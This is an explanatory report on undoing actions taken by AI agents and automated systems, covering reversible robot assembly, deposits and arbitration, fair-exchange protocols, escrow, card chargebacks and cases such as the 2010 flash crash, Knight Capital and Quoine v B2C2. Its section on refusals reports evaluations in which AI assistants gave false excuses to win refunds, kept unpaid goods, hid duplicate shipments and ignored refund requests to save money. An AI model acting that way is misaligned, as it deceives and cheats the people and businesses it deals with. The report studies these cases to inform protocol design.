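Getting the vial into its holder may not save the experiment. According to *AI for Science in Space* (2026), evidence of a useful recovery must also show that the sample is the right one, its contamination status is acceptable and later measurements are still usable. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that a retry can change the specimen, and that repeating a chemical synthesis wastes material if the instrument only needed calibration.

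A lost reply is particularly risky when the action is physical. If a robot adds a dose to a vial but its confirmation never arrives, repeating the command can double the dose. *Physical AI* recommends keeping a record of measured amounts and completed steps, then comparing it with the scene before sending another command. The comparison is necessary because someone may have moved the vial, or the sample may have been standing for too long.

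### A robot that can take its work apart

Industrial assembly offers one of the clearest cases of a physical undo. Lanese, Schultz and Ulidowski (2021), in *Reversible Execution for Robustness in Embodied AI and Industrial Robots*, describe a robot programming language in which each instruction belongs to one of three types:

- **Directly reversible.** The robot performs the same movement backwards, for example to return an arm to its previous position.
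- **Indirectly reversible.** The robot needs a different action, which the programmer specifies. The reverse of "insert screw" is "remove screw".
- **Non-reversible.** Cutting and welding have no reverse.

If a step fails, the robot works backwards through its recent steps and then tries again. The second attempt can succeed without a new plan because small differences in position and grip change the result. Because this cycle could repeat forever, a monitor checks for signs that the robot is stuck.

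Laursen, Ellekilde and Schultz (2018) reported the original experiment in *Modelling reversible execution of robotic assembly*. A robot assembled 100 copies of each of two industrial products. It ran into 22 errors and corrected 18 of them (82%) by reversing and retrying, leaving four errors in 200 assemblies for a person to deal with. With so few errors, the true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 95%. Lanese and colleagues do not report how well the robot would have done by retrying without reversing first.

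The robot recovered when a peg missed its hole or it failed to pick up a screw. When it dropped a tube, it reversed as far as the feeder and took a new one, so the recovery replaced the tube rather than restoring it. It could not recover when its air hose caught on the platform and pulled the gripper out of line. In another case, a crooked screw pushed a bracket out of position, which none of the robot's sensors could detect.

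A study of 13 industrial assembly cases found that about 76% of operations were reversible, though many had to be reversed with a different action. By comparison, Waghmare and Sufi's registry lists 24% of state-changing software tools as restorable or compensable. The two figures use different definitions, and assembly is a favourable case because screws and pegs are designed to be removed. The main step in the parts order is cutting, which this method could not undo, though it could help the supplier load and unload sheets.

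### Why moving backwards can be dangerous

A robot that has pushed a box forward cannot bring it back by reversing its arm, because it has to grip the box before it can pull. According to *Towards Error Handling in a DSL for Robot Assembly Tasks* (2014), most commercial robot controllers let a user step backwards through a program, but they reverse only the order of the commands. Undoing "close gripper" requires "open gripper", but such a controller repeats "close gripper". This is acceptable when a programmer is watching, which was the feature's main use, but it would be a poor basis for automatic compensation.

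Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, tested a more careful method on three AI models that control robot arms. A small added network estimates whether the current attempt will fail. If failure seems likely, the arm retraces its recent path, and the unchanged model tries again. The method records how the arm actually moved, because an obstacle may have blocked a commanded movement and reversing it would then undo something that never happened. On ten long simulated tasks, it gave these results:

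| Model | Success without retreating | Success with retreating | Net reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |

The retreat returns the arm only approximately to its earlier position. It does not put back objects the arm has displaced, and it may push them further. If the arm retreats past the point where it grasped something, the gripper opens again, which in a laboratory could drop a vial from a height.

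A retreat can also ruin an attempt that would have succeeded. If S is the share of attempts that succeed without help and F the share that fail, and the method rescues a fraction c of the failures but spoils a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by

c × F − b × S

On one set of easier tasks, π0.5 succeeded 99.2% of the time, so spoiling 1% of those successes would lower the success rate even if every failure were rescued. On the long tasks, a setting that triggered retreats more readily and allowed longer ones lowered π0.5's success from 94.7% to 92.8%. Landeg and Tambe suggest that the retreats may have used too much of the available time. They did not test a physical robot, so the figures do not include broken equipment or spilled samples.

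The robot should therefore check before any risky movement whose result it cannot repair by retreating. *HarnessPAI* (2026) gives the example of a simulated kitchen robot that knocks over a pot and cannot continue. A laboratory robot should likewise confirm that a bottle contains the right reagent before pouring it, because restoring an earlier version of the software cannot separate the mixture.

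### Injuries

Bodily harm can be remedied, but it has no compensating action. If the supplier's machine crushes a worker's hand, the supplier can pay for treatment and a court can award damages, but neither reverses the injury. Gray included legal redress among compensating transactions. That makes sense for an underpaid employee, because the employer can still pay the missing money. Payment for an injury substitutes for something it cannot restore, so a saga should never mark the step as undone just because someone has paid.

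An automatic undo could injure someone. Suppose a sheet jams and a machinist reaches into the machine to free it. At that moment the manufacturer's agent, which has no way to detect the machinist, cancels the order, and the supplier's software responds by running the machine backwards.

A company that cancels a job should therefore ask the supplier to stop it and report what remains, without commanding any movement. The supplier's own safety controls should govern when the machine may move, and a person should confirm that nobody is inside before it restarts.

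## What if the counterparty refuses to compensate?

A saga's coordinator can handle a counterparty's crash by resending its request until the other system is running again, but resending does not help if the counterparty has declined the request. Formal models in which every compensation eventually succeeds leave this case out. Herlihy, Liskov and Shrira (2019) point out in *Cross-chain Deals and Adversarial Commerce* that transactions are usually designed on the assumption that parties can fail only by crashing, whereas trade between parties who distrust each other has to allow for any kind of misbehaviour.

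### Honest and dishonest refusals

Suppose the supplier demanded the €20,000 for the parts order in advance, and the manufacturer now cancels and asks for it back. The supplier might refuse for several reasons:

| Reason | Example | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Costs already incurred | The supplier has cut €3,000 worth of metal | An offer to pay for the cut metal |
| Doubt about the request | The request comes from an account the supplier does not know | Proof that the sender may cancel |
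| A legal bar | A court has frozen the money | A further court order |
| Insolvency | The supplier has spent the money and cannot pay its debts | Money that someone else set aside beforehand |
| Gain | The supplier would rather have €20,000 than keep the customer | A penalty larger than the gain |

Only the last reason is dishonest in itself, but a dishonest supplier can use any of the others as a pretext. WS-BusinessActivity's Fail message would look much the same in every case.

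A counterparty has reason to doubt a compensation request from an AI agent. In Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), six assistants emailed simulated recipients to try to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day claim period had ended. Fable 5.1 falsely blamed the late request on a family illness, and Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why the user could not complete a bank's identity checks. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days. A company that gave in to persistence would sometimes pay money it did not owe.

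Agents also keep things for financial gain. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model ran a simulated vending business for a year to make as much money as possible. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A lost reply can easily cause a duplicate shipment, and a supplier that relied on such a customer to report the duplicate would not get its goods back.

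In a version of the vending test where models compete, Claude Opus 5 refunded customers only $8.54 across six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In one run it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, so withholding refunds wasn't necessary to win. A few simulated runs can't show how often agents would refuse real customers, but Opus 5's reasoning suggests that a clear penalty might have changed its behaviour.

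### How large must a deposit be?

One possible penalty is the loss of a deposit d, which the supplier places with a third party before the order begins. If the supplier keeps a refund R that it owes, it loses the deposit with probability q. The manufacturer also stops ordering, which costs the supplier V in future profit.

Returning the money costs the supplier R. Keeping it costs q·d + V on average. A supplier that cares only about money will therefore return it if

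R ≤ q·d + V

With R = €20,000, V = €5,000 and q = 0.9, the deposit must be at least (€20,000 − €5,000) / 0.9, or about €16,667. The figure depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Chance of losing the deposit | No future business | €5,000 of future profit | €15,000 of future profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €22,222 | €16,667 | €5,556 |
| 70% | €28,571 | €21,429 | €7,143 |
| 50% | €40,000 | €30,000 | €10,000 |

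The prospect of future business can be a weaker incentive to compensate than it appears. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that reputation depends on a persistent identity, because an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new identity. A supplier that can do this, or that is about to close down, risks little future business by refusing to compensate.

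One deposit also cannot cover many orders. Suppose ten customers have each paid €20,000 in advance and the supplier keeps all of it. The supplier gains €200,000 but loses at most €50,000 in future profit and, on average, €15,000 from the shared deposit. Each order therefore needs its own deposit, or the third party has to limit how much prepaid money the supplier may hold at once.

Separate deposits tie up a lot of money. If the supplier pays 8% interest a year, a deposit of €16,667 costs it about €110 for 30 days, which it will probably add to the price. With 50 open orders, it would need more than €800,000 for deposits. This may partly explain why deposits are uncommon in agent services. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) reports that users in most current deployments pay the fee upfront and bear the remaining risk. The paper proposes a common standard for how such services should handle deposits,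 claims and reimbursements.

A deposit large enough to deter the supplier may still be too small to repay the manufacturer. If the supplier refuses anyway and the manufacturer receives the full €16,667 deposit, the manufacturer is €3,333 short. Full repayment requires a deposit of at least €20,000. The difference matters most when the supplier is insolvent, because the threat of a penalty cannot make it return money it does not have.

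The condition also assumes that the supplier wants to make money. Herlihy and colleagues warn against relying on this because some parties have other aims. Their example is a foreign power willing to pay to disrupt an economy.

### Who decides that the supplier loses its deposit?

Somebody has to decide whether the refusal was wrong, and that judge will make mistakes. Let p be the chance that a supplier loses its deposit even though it returned the money. Returning the money now costs R + p·d on average, so the condition becomes

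R ≤ (q − p)·d + V

If p is 0.1, the minimum deposit rises from €16,667 to €18,750. An honest supplier would then expect to lose €1,875 per disputed order, which is a good reason not to take part. If the judge cannot tell honest suppliers from dishonest ones, then q = p and no deposit is large enough.

False accusations become more likely if the manufacturer receives the lost deposit. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that a customer who challenges an agent's work must post a bond equal to the agent's own. The work counts as successful if the customer doesn't challenge it within a set period. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides.

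If the loser of the dispute forfeits its bond to the winner, a claimant who makes a false claim wins d with probability p and loses d with probability 1 − p. False claimants therefore lose money on average as long as the judge accepts fewer than half of all false claims. However, a small customer with a valid claim may be unable to raise the €18,750 bond.

The judge may also be dishonest. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security when agents buy and sell, describes four ways to corrupt an evaluator, an agent that decides whether to release a payment:

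- The seller bribes the evaluator.
- An attacker registers many evaluators so that the system is likely to choose one of them.
- The same party secretly runs both the seller and the evaluator.
- An attacker interferes with the assignment and inserts its own evaluator.

A larger deposit makes bribery more attractive. In the original example, a dishonest supplier would lose €15,000 of its deposit on average, so it could profitably pay a judge almost that much for a guaranteed win. The judge therefore needs something to lose, such as a deposit of its own or a reputation worth more than the bribe.

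Some disputes need no judge because a program can check the facts. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), an agent has to supply a formal proof that it has met the agreed goal. The program releases the payment without anyone's approval if the proof is valid, and refunds the money if no valid proof arrives by the deadline. This would suit a goal such as "the hotel has confirmed all three nights", which a program can check against records. If the goal depended on the size of a metal part, the program would have to rely on a report from someone who had measured it.

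*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends naming human arbitrators and the standards of evidence in advance, but notes that the arbitrators can unwind an agreement only at human speed.

### Why somebody has to be trusted

Two companies may still need a third party to reverse a sale safely, however well they design their exchange of messages. Suppose the manufacturer has paid for the parts and holds a digital certificate of ownership for them, and both companies agree to reverse the sale. The supplier should return the money and the manufacturer should return the certificate, but whichever company goes first, the other can keep both.

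Computer scientists call this problem fair exchange. A protocol is fair if no honest party loses anything valuable when the other cheats. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, recount Even and Yacobi's 1980 proof that two parties who distrust each other cannot achieve this alone. It applies to electronic items that change hands whole:

1. Assume that a fair protocol exists. In some round, the manufacturer first has everything it needs to obtain the money.
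2. The supplier does not trust the manufacturer, so it will take part in that round only if it obtained the certificate in an earlier one.
3. After the earlier round, the supplier therefore had both the certificate and the money. It could have stopped there, so the protocol was not fair.

Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange requires an identified process that everyone trusts beforehand, even when communication is synchronous, meaning that messages arrive within a known time. A faster or more reliable network therefore does not remove this requirement.

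The companies can still reduce the amount at risk. If they return the money and the parts in 20 instalments of €1,000 each, the supplier can gain only €1,000 by stopping early. That is less than the €5,000 of future business it would lose, so it has no reason to cheat even without a deposit. The proof still holds, because an honest party may lose an instalment.

Instalments do not work for something that is useful only as a whole, such as a signature. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* defines a protocol as fair if, whenever one party has obtained the other's signature, the other will almost certainly obtain the first party's signature too. Even this probabilistic fairness requires a trusted third party.

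### Calling the third party only in a dispute

The third party, or trustee, can collect both items, check them against their descriptions and pass them on. This is fair but requires the trustee to handle every exchange. An optimistic protocol involves the trustee only if something goes wrong. Suppose the manufacturer buys a digital file from the supplier. In a protocol from Pagnia and colleagues:

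1. The supplier encrypts the file with a new key. It then encrypts the key so that only the trustee can read it, and signs a message that covers both and describes the file and the price.
2. The manufacturer checks the signature and pays.
3. The supplier sends the key, and the manufacturer opens the file. Normally the exchange ends here, and the trustee never hears of it.
4. If the key does not arrive, the manufacturer asks the trustee to decrypt its copy. If that copy is useless, the supplier's signature proves who cheated.

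This works because the trustee can produce the missing item. The trustee may instead be able to revoke an item, such as a payment. The owner of the revocable item should then send it first, since the trustee can take it back if nothing arrives in return. But many payments can be revoked for only a few weeks.

Pagnia and colleagues require that neither party may revoke its own item. Otherwise the manufacturer could pay, receive the file and then take back the payment. A party that can undo a step on its own could use that power to cheat. This is a reason for an agent protocol to check a request to reverse a step before carrying it out.

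They rank compensation below both methods because a substitute is not what the parties wanted. Compensation can also reward fraud, since a customer who falsely reports that the file never arrived can end up with both the file and the compensation. Resending the file would give that customer only a second copy, which is of no use to them.

Optimistic protocols have an unavoidable weakness of their own. In *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*, Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved that when a protocol is fair and lets both sides reach a timely result, a party that holds off calling the trustee gives its opponent an advantage. A supplier might use this to delay its signature while it looks for a better-paying job. The manufacturer can limit the delay by calling the trustee sooner, but then it loses some of the savings the optimistic protocol was meant to bring.

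### Deals among several parties

Herlihy and colleagues extend the idea to exchanges with more than two parties. In their example, Bob will sell two theatre tickets for 100 coins, and Carol will pay 101. Alice, a broker, wants to arrange the sale and keep one coin. She starts with neither the tickets nor the coins, so the deal cannot be made through simple swaps, in which each party commits something it already owns.

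The tickets and the coins are entries on two separate blockchains, which are shared ledgers that nobody can secretly alter. Each ledger can run small programs called smart contracts. The deal uses these for escrow, which means that a program holds an asset until agreed conditions are met:

1. Bob puts the tickets in escrow, and Carol puts in 101 coins. Neither can now sell the same asset to someone else.
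2. The parties make provisional transfers. Bob's tickets go to Alice and then to Carol, while Carol's coins go to Alice, who passes 100 of them to Bob.
3. Each party checks what it would receive. Only Carol can judge whether these are the right seats.
4. If everyone votes to commit, the transfers become final. Otherwise, the escrow returns everything.

After step 2, the escrow programs have recorded two possible owners for each asset:

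| Asset in escrow | Owner if the deal commits | Owner if it aborts |
|---|---|---|
| Two tickets | Carol | Bob |
| 100 coins | Bob | Carol |
| 1 coin | Alice | Carol |

If the deal aborts, Bob gets the tickets back without needing anyone's cooperation, because Carol never had control of them.

A classical transaction would also guarantee that all the transfers happen or none do. Herlihy and colleagues show why this is impossible when parties may misbehave. In another example, Alice brokers a currency exchange between Bob and Carol and speeds it up by using her own coins. A virus then stops Alice from communicating with Bob, but not with Carol. Bob gets a refund, and Carol's exchange goes through. Only some of the transfers happen, but Bob and Carol are both fine, and Alice, who departed from the protocol, bears any loss.

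The standard they use instead is that everyone who follows the protocol ends up "no worse off". They turn this into three properties:

- **Safety.** Every party that follows the protocol ends with a result it considers acceptable. Completing all the transfers and completing none are always acceptable, and a party may accept others, such as two tickets for the price of two when it wanted three.
- **Weak liveness.** No asset of such a party stays in escrow forever.
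- **Strong liveness.** If all parties follow the protocol and accept the terms, all the transfers happen. No protocol can guarantee this while messages may take unlimited time.

Safety holds for an honest party even if everyone else cheats, whereas many other fault-tolerant protocols need more than two-thirds of the participants to be honest. Weak liveness rules out the indefinite blocking that can occur in two-phase commit.

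### Two ways to end a deal

Herlihy and colleagues give two protocols for the vote. The first, the timelock protocol, uses deadlines. Each party votes on the ledger that holds what it will receive, and others copy the vote to the ledgers where they need it. For example, Bob wants to vote on the coin ledger, and Carol then copies his vote to the ticket ledger to get the tickets.

Fixed deadlines would be unsafe. Suppose it takes up to two hours to notice a vote and copy it. Alice could vote on the coin ledger just before its deadline, so the ticket ledger's deadline has to be two hours later to give Carol time to copy the vote. But Alice could also vote at the last moment on the ticket ledger, so the coin ledger's deadline would have to be two hours after the ticket ledger's, which is impossible.

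The protocol therefore allows more time for each signature a vote collects on its way:

deadline for a vote = start + (number of signatures) × Δ

where Δ is the maximum delay. With Δ at two hours, a direct vote must arrive within two hours, one that another party has forwarded within four, and one that two parties have forwarded within six. If any of the three parties' votes is still missing after six hours, the escrow returns its assets.

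The second protocol records all votes in order on a single shared ledger, the certified blockchain. The deal commits if everyone votes to commit before anyone votes to abort. A party that has waited too long can change its vote to abort. Each escrow program acts on a certificate that enough of the shared ledger's operators have signed.

| | Timelock | Certified blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about delays | A known maximum | No known maximum at first, but delays eventually settle down |
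| How an unfinished deal ends | The escrow refunds everyone at the deadline | A party votes to abort |
| Effect of a long attack on the network | A party may lose what it was due to receive | Assets stay locked until the attack ends |
| Extra trust required | None in a central ledger | The ledger's operators must not ignore a deal |

The shared ledger reintroduces a kind of central party. Herlihy and colleagues outline a proof that any protocol that tolerates periods of unlimited delay needs one. The timelock protocol does without one, but a participant that goes offline at the wrong moment can lose both sides of the trade. If Alice and Carol cannot copy Bob's vote in time, Bob may end up with both the coins and the tickets. A longer Δ makes this attack more expensive, but it also means that an unsuccessful deal takes longer to unwind.

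Neither protocol reverses a deal after it has committed. If Carol later finds that the theatre has cancelled the play, Bob will already have the coins and can refuse to return them. The parties would have to leave the coins in escrow until the performance to keep a reversal enforceable, and Bob would have to wait for the money.

### What an escrow cannot hold

These guarantees cover only assets that a ledger fully controls. Herlihy and colleagues explicitly assume that Alice does not send Carol paper tickets outside the system. Most of the parts order takes place outside any such system.

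Escrow protects the manufacturer if the supplier refuses to refund, but it can still leave the supplier unpaid. Suppose the manufacturer puts the €20,000 in escrow, to be refunded unless both companies vote to commit by Friday. On Wednesday, the supplier cuts all four sheets, worth €8,000. The manufacturer then withholds its vote, so the escrow refunds the €20,000 on Friday. The supplier did everything it promised, but it has lost €7,200 because the cut metal is worth only €800 as scrap.

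The escrow program could return a digital ownership certificate for the metal to the supplier, but the sheets would still be in pieces. It can also hold a transferable truck booking if the carrier issues one, but it cannot make the truck arrive.

For the drawing, the protocol fails at an earlier stage, because each party has to check what it will receive before it votes. Once a supplier's engineer has opened the drawing to check it, a vote to abort can return the file but can't make its contents secret again.

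The companies can cover the supplier's risk with money. For example, if the manufacturer withdraws after the metal is cut, the escrow could pay the supplier €7,200 of the €20,000 and refund the other €12,800. The program would then need a way to check whether the supplier had cut the metal, because the supplier would gain by reporting that it had. An inspector could confirm it, but both companies would have to trust the inspector.

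## Who can enforce a reversal today, and who bears the loss?

Card networks, stock exchanges and courts can all take money back from a party that refuses to return it, because they control the payment or the records, or because the state enforces their orders. Each covers only certain mistakes, usually for a limited time. None can restore cut metal or make a disclosed drawing secret again, so in the parts order they matter mainly for the payments.

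### Taking money back from a seller

Suppose the manufacturer's agent pays the carrier's €1,200 with a company credit card. The payment can go through four stages:

1. Authorisation: the bank that issued the card checks it and sets aside €1,200 of the manufacturer's credit. No money has moved yet.
2. Capture: the carrier claims the money, often when it delivers the service.
3. Refund: the carrier sends some or all of the money back voluntarily.
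4. Chargeback: if the carrier refuses a refund, the manufacturer complains to its own bank. If the complaint fits the card network's rules, the bank takes the money back from the carrier's bank, which takes it from the carrier. The carrier can contest this with evidence such as a signed delivery note, and the network decides if the two banks cannot agree.

The carrier accepted these rules to take cards, so nobody needs its consent when a dispute arises. If the carrier is insolvent, its bank normally bears the loss, which is why banks often hold back part of a risky seller's income.

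Visa and Mastercard generally allow about 120 days to dispute a charge for a service that was never provided. US law also lets consumers dispute a billing error in writing within 60 days of the first statement that contains it, and limits their liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50.

These protections fit fraud and non-delivery better than an agent's mistake. If the manufacturer's agent books a truck for the wrong day and the truck arrives as ordered, the carrier has kept its side of the contract. The manufacturer gave the agent the card, so the bank would probably treat the payment as authorised. Buyers can also abuse chargebacks by falsely claiming non-delivery, which an honest seller may be unable to disprove.

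### Final payments and a refundable alternative

x402 is a protocol that lets an agent pay for something in the course of an ordinary web request. The server replies with a price, and the agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. The server then delivers what the agent asked for. In x402's "exact" scheme, nobody can reverse the payment once it has gone through, and a refund is a separate payment that the seller chooses to make. Mohammadkhani and colleagues consider this suitable for data and other small purchases. If a request costs one cent, arguing over a failed one would cost more than paying again.

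For larger purchases they propose the Agentic Settlement Protocol, which adds a hold much like a card authorisation. A booking with the carrier would work like this:

1. The carrier's system reserves a truck and reports when the reservation expires.
2. The manufacturer's agent signs the offer, and €1,200 in stablecoins goes into an escrow program.
3. The carrier's system confirms the booking. The operator, the company that runs the payment service, signs a receipt and instructs the escrow program to pay the carrier. This is the capture.
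4. If the carrier cannot confirm, the operator returns the money. If the operator does nothing, the manufacturer's agent can reclaim it after the hold expires.

The truck reservation and the payment hold run on separate systems, so they cannot expire at exactly the same moment. The protocol therefore uses three deadlines:

t_issue + M < t_h ≤ t_e − δ

t_issue is the latest time the operator's software may ask the carrier to confirm, t_h is when the manufacturer can reclaim its money, and t_e is when the truck reservation expires. M is the time allowed to complete a capture, and δ allows for differences between clocks. In the planned first version, M is less than five minutes and δ is 30 seconds.

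Suppose the truck reservation lasts until noon, the payment hold expires at 11:59, and the software can ask the carrier for confirmation no later than 11:53. If the carrier confirms at 11:52, the operator has time to capture the payment by 11:57. At 11:54, the software won't ask for confirmation, even though the truck and the money are both still reserved.

The margin may still be too short if the operator's system breaks down after the carrier has confirmed. The capture may then arrive after 11:59, and the escrow program will reject it. The manufacturer can then take its money back, leaving the carrier with a confirmed booking and no payment. Mohammadkhani and colleagues assign this loss to the operator, which has to pay the carrier from its own funds, so the carrier is protected only if those funds are large enough.

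### What the operator can get wrong

Apart from a fee, the escrow program lets the operator send money only to the seller or back to the buyer. But the operator decides when to capture the payment, and the protocol relies on it not to invent evidence. For most bookings, that evidence is the operator's signed record of what the seller's system reported. The operator is answerable if it signs a false statement, but the record does not prove that the seller will send a truck.

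The manufacturer can challenge the capture for a limited time, for example 24 hours after a confirmed booking. If the truck is due next week, that period ends before anyone can see whether it arrives. The protocol permits two separate charges, so the manufacturer could pay a deposit on confirmation and the rest after delivery. For custom work such as the metal parts, the seller's own signed statement can trigger payment, and the example challenge period is 72 hours.

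After capture, the seller's system calculates any refund, so if the carrier's system reports that the carrier owes nothing, the manufacturer gets nothing unless an arbiter overrules that result during the challenge period. By default, the protocol allows refunds for at least 30 days. Once the refund period ends, the escrow program rejects them, although the seller may still legally owe money.

The operator's fund also covers refunds that a seller cannot pay, so the operator limits how much refundable money each seller may have outstanding. Mohammadkhani and colleagues describe a seller with a limit of $100,000 and $90,000 outstanding. If the operator checked the limit only when payments arrived, it could issue a hundred offers of $1,000 at once and end up exposed to $190,000. The protocol therefore reserves part of the limit for each offer as it goes out.

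All three authors work for XDC AI, which would operate the first version. Their draft of 31 August 2026 has no measured results, so nobody yet knows how often captures would arrive late or whether the operator's fund would be large enough.

### Cancelled trades after the 2010 flash crash

A stock exchange can cancel a trade even if one side wants to keep it. The most prominent use of this power followed the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes. In *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, Mary Schapiro (2010), then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, described one stock that started and ended the day above $40 but traded at a penny in between.

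The penny trades probably came from stub quotes, which are placeholder offers that firms post without expecting anyone to accept them. When the serious offers ran out, automated orders to sell at any price matched with the placeholders.

The exchanges already had rules for such errors. According to the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010), they could cancel a trade during normal hours only if its price differed from a reference price, usually the last sale, by at least:

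| Reference price | Minimum difference |
|---|---|
| $25 or less | 10% |
| More than $25, up to $50 | 5% |
| More than $50 | 3% |

When the SEC (2009) announced these rules, it said a review generally had to start within 30 minutes of the trade and finish within another 30.

On 6 May the exchanges set a much wider price threshold for cancelling trades. After the market closed, their officials agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. Schapiro's early count was 286 affected securities. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives later figures of more than 20,000 cancelled trades in over 300 securities, and reports that many other trades at very low prices were not cancelled.

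A fixed cutoff is quick to apply but treats similar losses very differently. If a stock's last price before 2:40 was $40, the exchange cancelled a sale at $16 but let a sale at $17 stand, so the second seller lost $23 a share.

Cancellation could also hurt people who traded in good faith. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 of those shares at $15 and resold them at $38 a few minutes later. The exchange would cancel the purchase but not the resale, so the trader would still owe the second buyer 1,000 shares. Replacing them at $40 would turn a gain of $23,000 into a loss of $2,000. FOW reports that trading firms considered the possibility of cancellation, among other things, after their systems shut down during the crash. An unpredictable power to undo trades could therefore discourage the buyers who would help prices recover.

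Schapiro (2010), in *Opening Statement at CFTC-SEC Joint Advisory Committee Meeting*, called the process behind the 60% threshold "neither clear nor transparent". In September the SEC (2010) approved rules that clarified how exchanges cancel erroneous trades. The threshold became 30% for events affecting more than 20 stocks.

### How little Knight Capital got back

A software error at Knight Capital, a large US broker, tested the new rules on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. The old code on that server kept sending orders without checking whether earlier ones had already filled the customer's request. Another part of Knight's system had that information but did not pass it on. The effect was much like retrying a request after a lost reply, without an idempotency key.

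In 45 minutes, Knight's error turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). The cancellations applied to trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 a.m. at prices at least 30% away from the day's opening price, according to the exchange's notice, quoted by NPR (2012). Few of Knight's trades had moved prices that far. The SEC identified only 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

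Knight wanted to cancel more trades, but the SEC held to the rules, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by the campaign group Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012). The law firm CMS's *SEC* (2012) quotes Schapiro's view that clear cancellation rules had given the market certainty. The rules also let Knight's counterparties keep their gains, so someone who had sold shares to Knight at 15% above the opening price did not have to return the money.

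Knight Capital Group (2012) raised $400 million within days to stay in business by issuing stock that investors could convert into about 267 million ordinary shares. Its existing shareholders therefore bore much of the cost of the rescue by giving up part of the company. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges that it had lacked adequate safeguards.

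### When the contract makes a trade irreversible

The operator of a trading platform may have full technical control over its records and still have no right to reverse a trade. The Singapore Court of Appeal reached this result in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a case about automated trading in bitcoin and ether. Quoine ran the platform, and B2C2 traded on it.

1. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update a program that supplied most of the platform's buy and sell offers. The program stopped posting offers, and the existing ones gradually ran out.
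2. On 19 April, with few offers left, the platform's software concluded that two traders might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
3. B2C2's software also had too few market prices to work with. It fell back on an offer to sell at about 10 bitcoin per ether, a placeholder its programmer had included partly so that the software would always keep running.
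4. The two programs made 13 trades at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received roughly 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether, which were worth only about 12 bitcoin.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. B2C2's placeholder price resembled the stub quotes of 2010, but Quoine's terms of use described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine claimed a right to cancel trades at an "aberrant" price in a separate risk notice on its website, but the courts held that it had no contractual right to do so and had broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing the trades.

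Quoine also argued that the trades were void because of a mistake. In Singapore, this argument generally requires that one party was mistaken about a term of the contract and that the other party knew it. The court found that both programs had worked as designed. The traders had mistakenly assumed that the platform would function properly, but this was not a term of their contracts with B2C2.

The judges assessed B2C2's knowledge by looking at the programmer's state of mind, because the program always gave the same output for the same input. They asked whether the programmer had known, or should have known, that only someone acting by mistake would accept the offer, and had intended to profit from this. Knowledge gained later would also count if someone noticed a mistake and let the program run to exploit it. The court found no such knowledge or intention at B2C2.

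Four of the five judges formed the majority, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). Their decision came 34 months after the trades, and B2C2 still did not get the bitcoin back. The trial judge had declined to order its return because the price had risen so much that returning it would cause Quoine substantial hardship. B2C2 had to seek damages instead, and the amount was still to be determined.

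The Singapore court's test is hard to apply to a language-model agent, which can give different outputs for the same input and make choices that no programmer considered. Suppose the supplier's agent detects that a customer has typed €200,000 instead of €20,000, and accepts the order anyway. A court might consider what the developer intended, what the supplier knew, or what the agent logged before accepting. The judgment does not settle which of these would count. Companies can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing beforehand which prices either side may reject as errors.

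### A legal right to correct an error

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no person reviewed them. In two situations, Section 10 lets one party avoid the effect of an error in an electronic message between the parties.

In the first situation, the parties have agreed to check for errors. Suppose a US manufacturer and its supplier agree to repeat every quantity back to each other before accepting an order. A fault changes "4 sheets" to "40 sheets" on the way to the supplier, and the supplier skips the check. If the manufacturer did its part of the check and the supplier's part would have caught the change, the manufacturer can avoid the effect of the incorrect order.

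The second protects an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with another party's electronic agent. If a customer types 40 instead of 4 and the agent offers no chance to prevent or correct the error, the customer can cancel. The customer must notify the seller promptly on discovering the mistake, must take reasonable steps to return anything received, and must not have benefited from it. A confirmation screen that shows the quantity usually removes this right, because it gives the customer a chance to correct the number.

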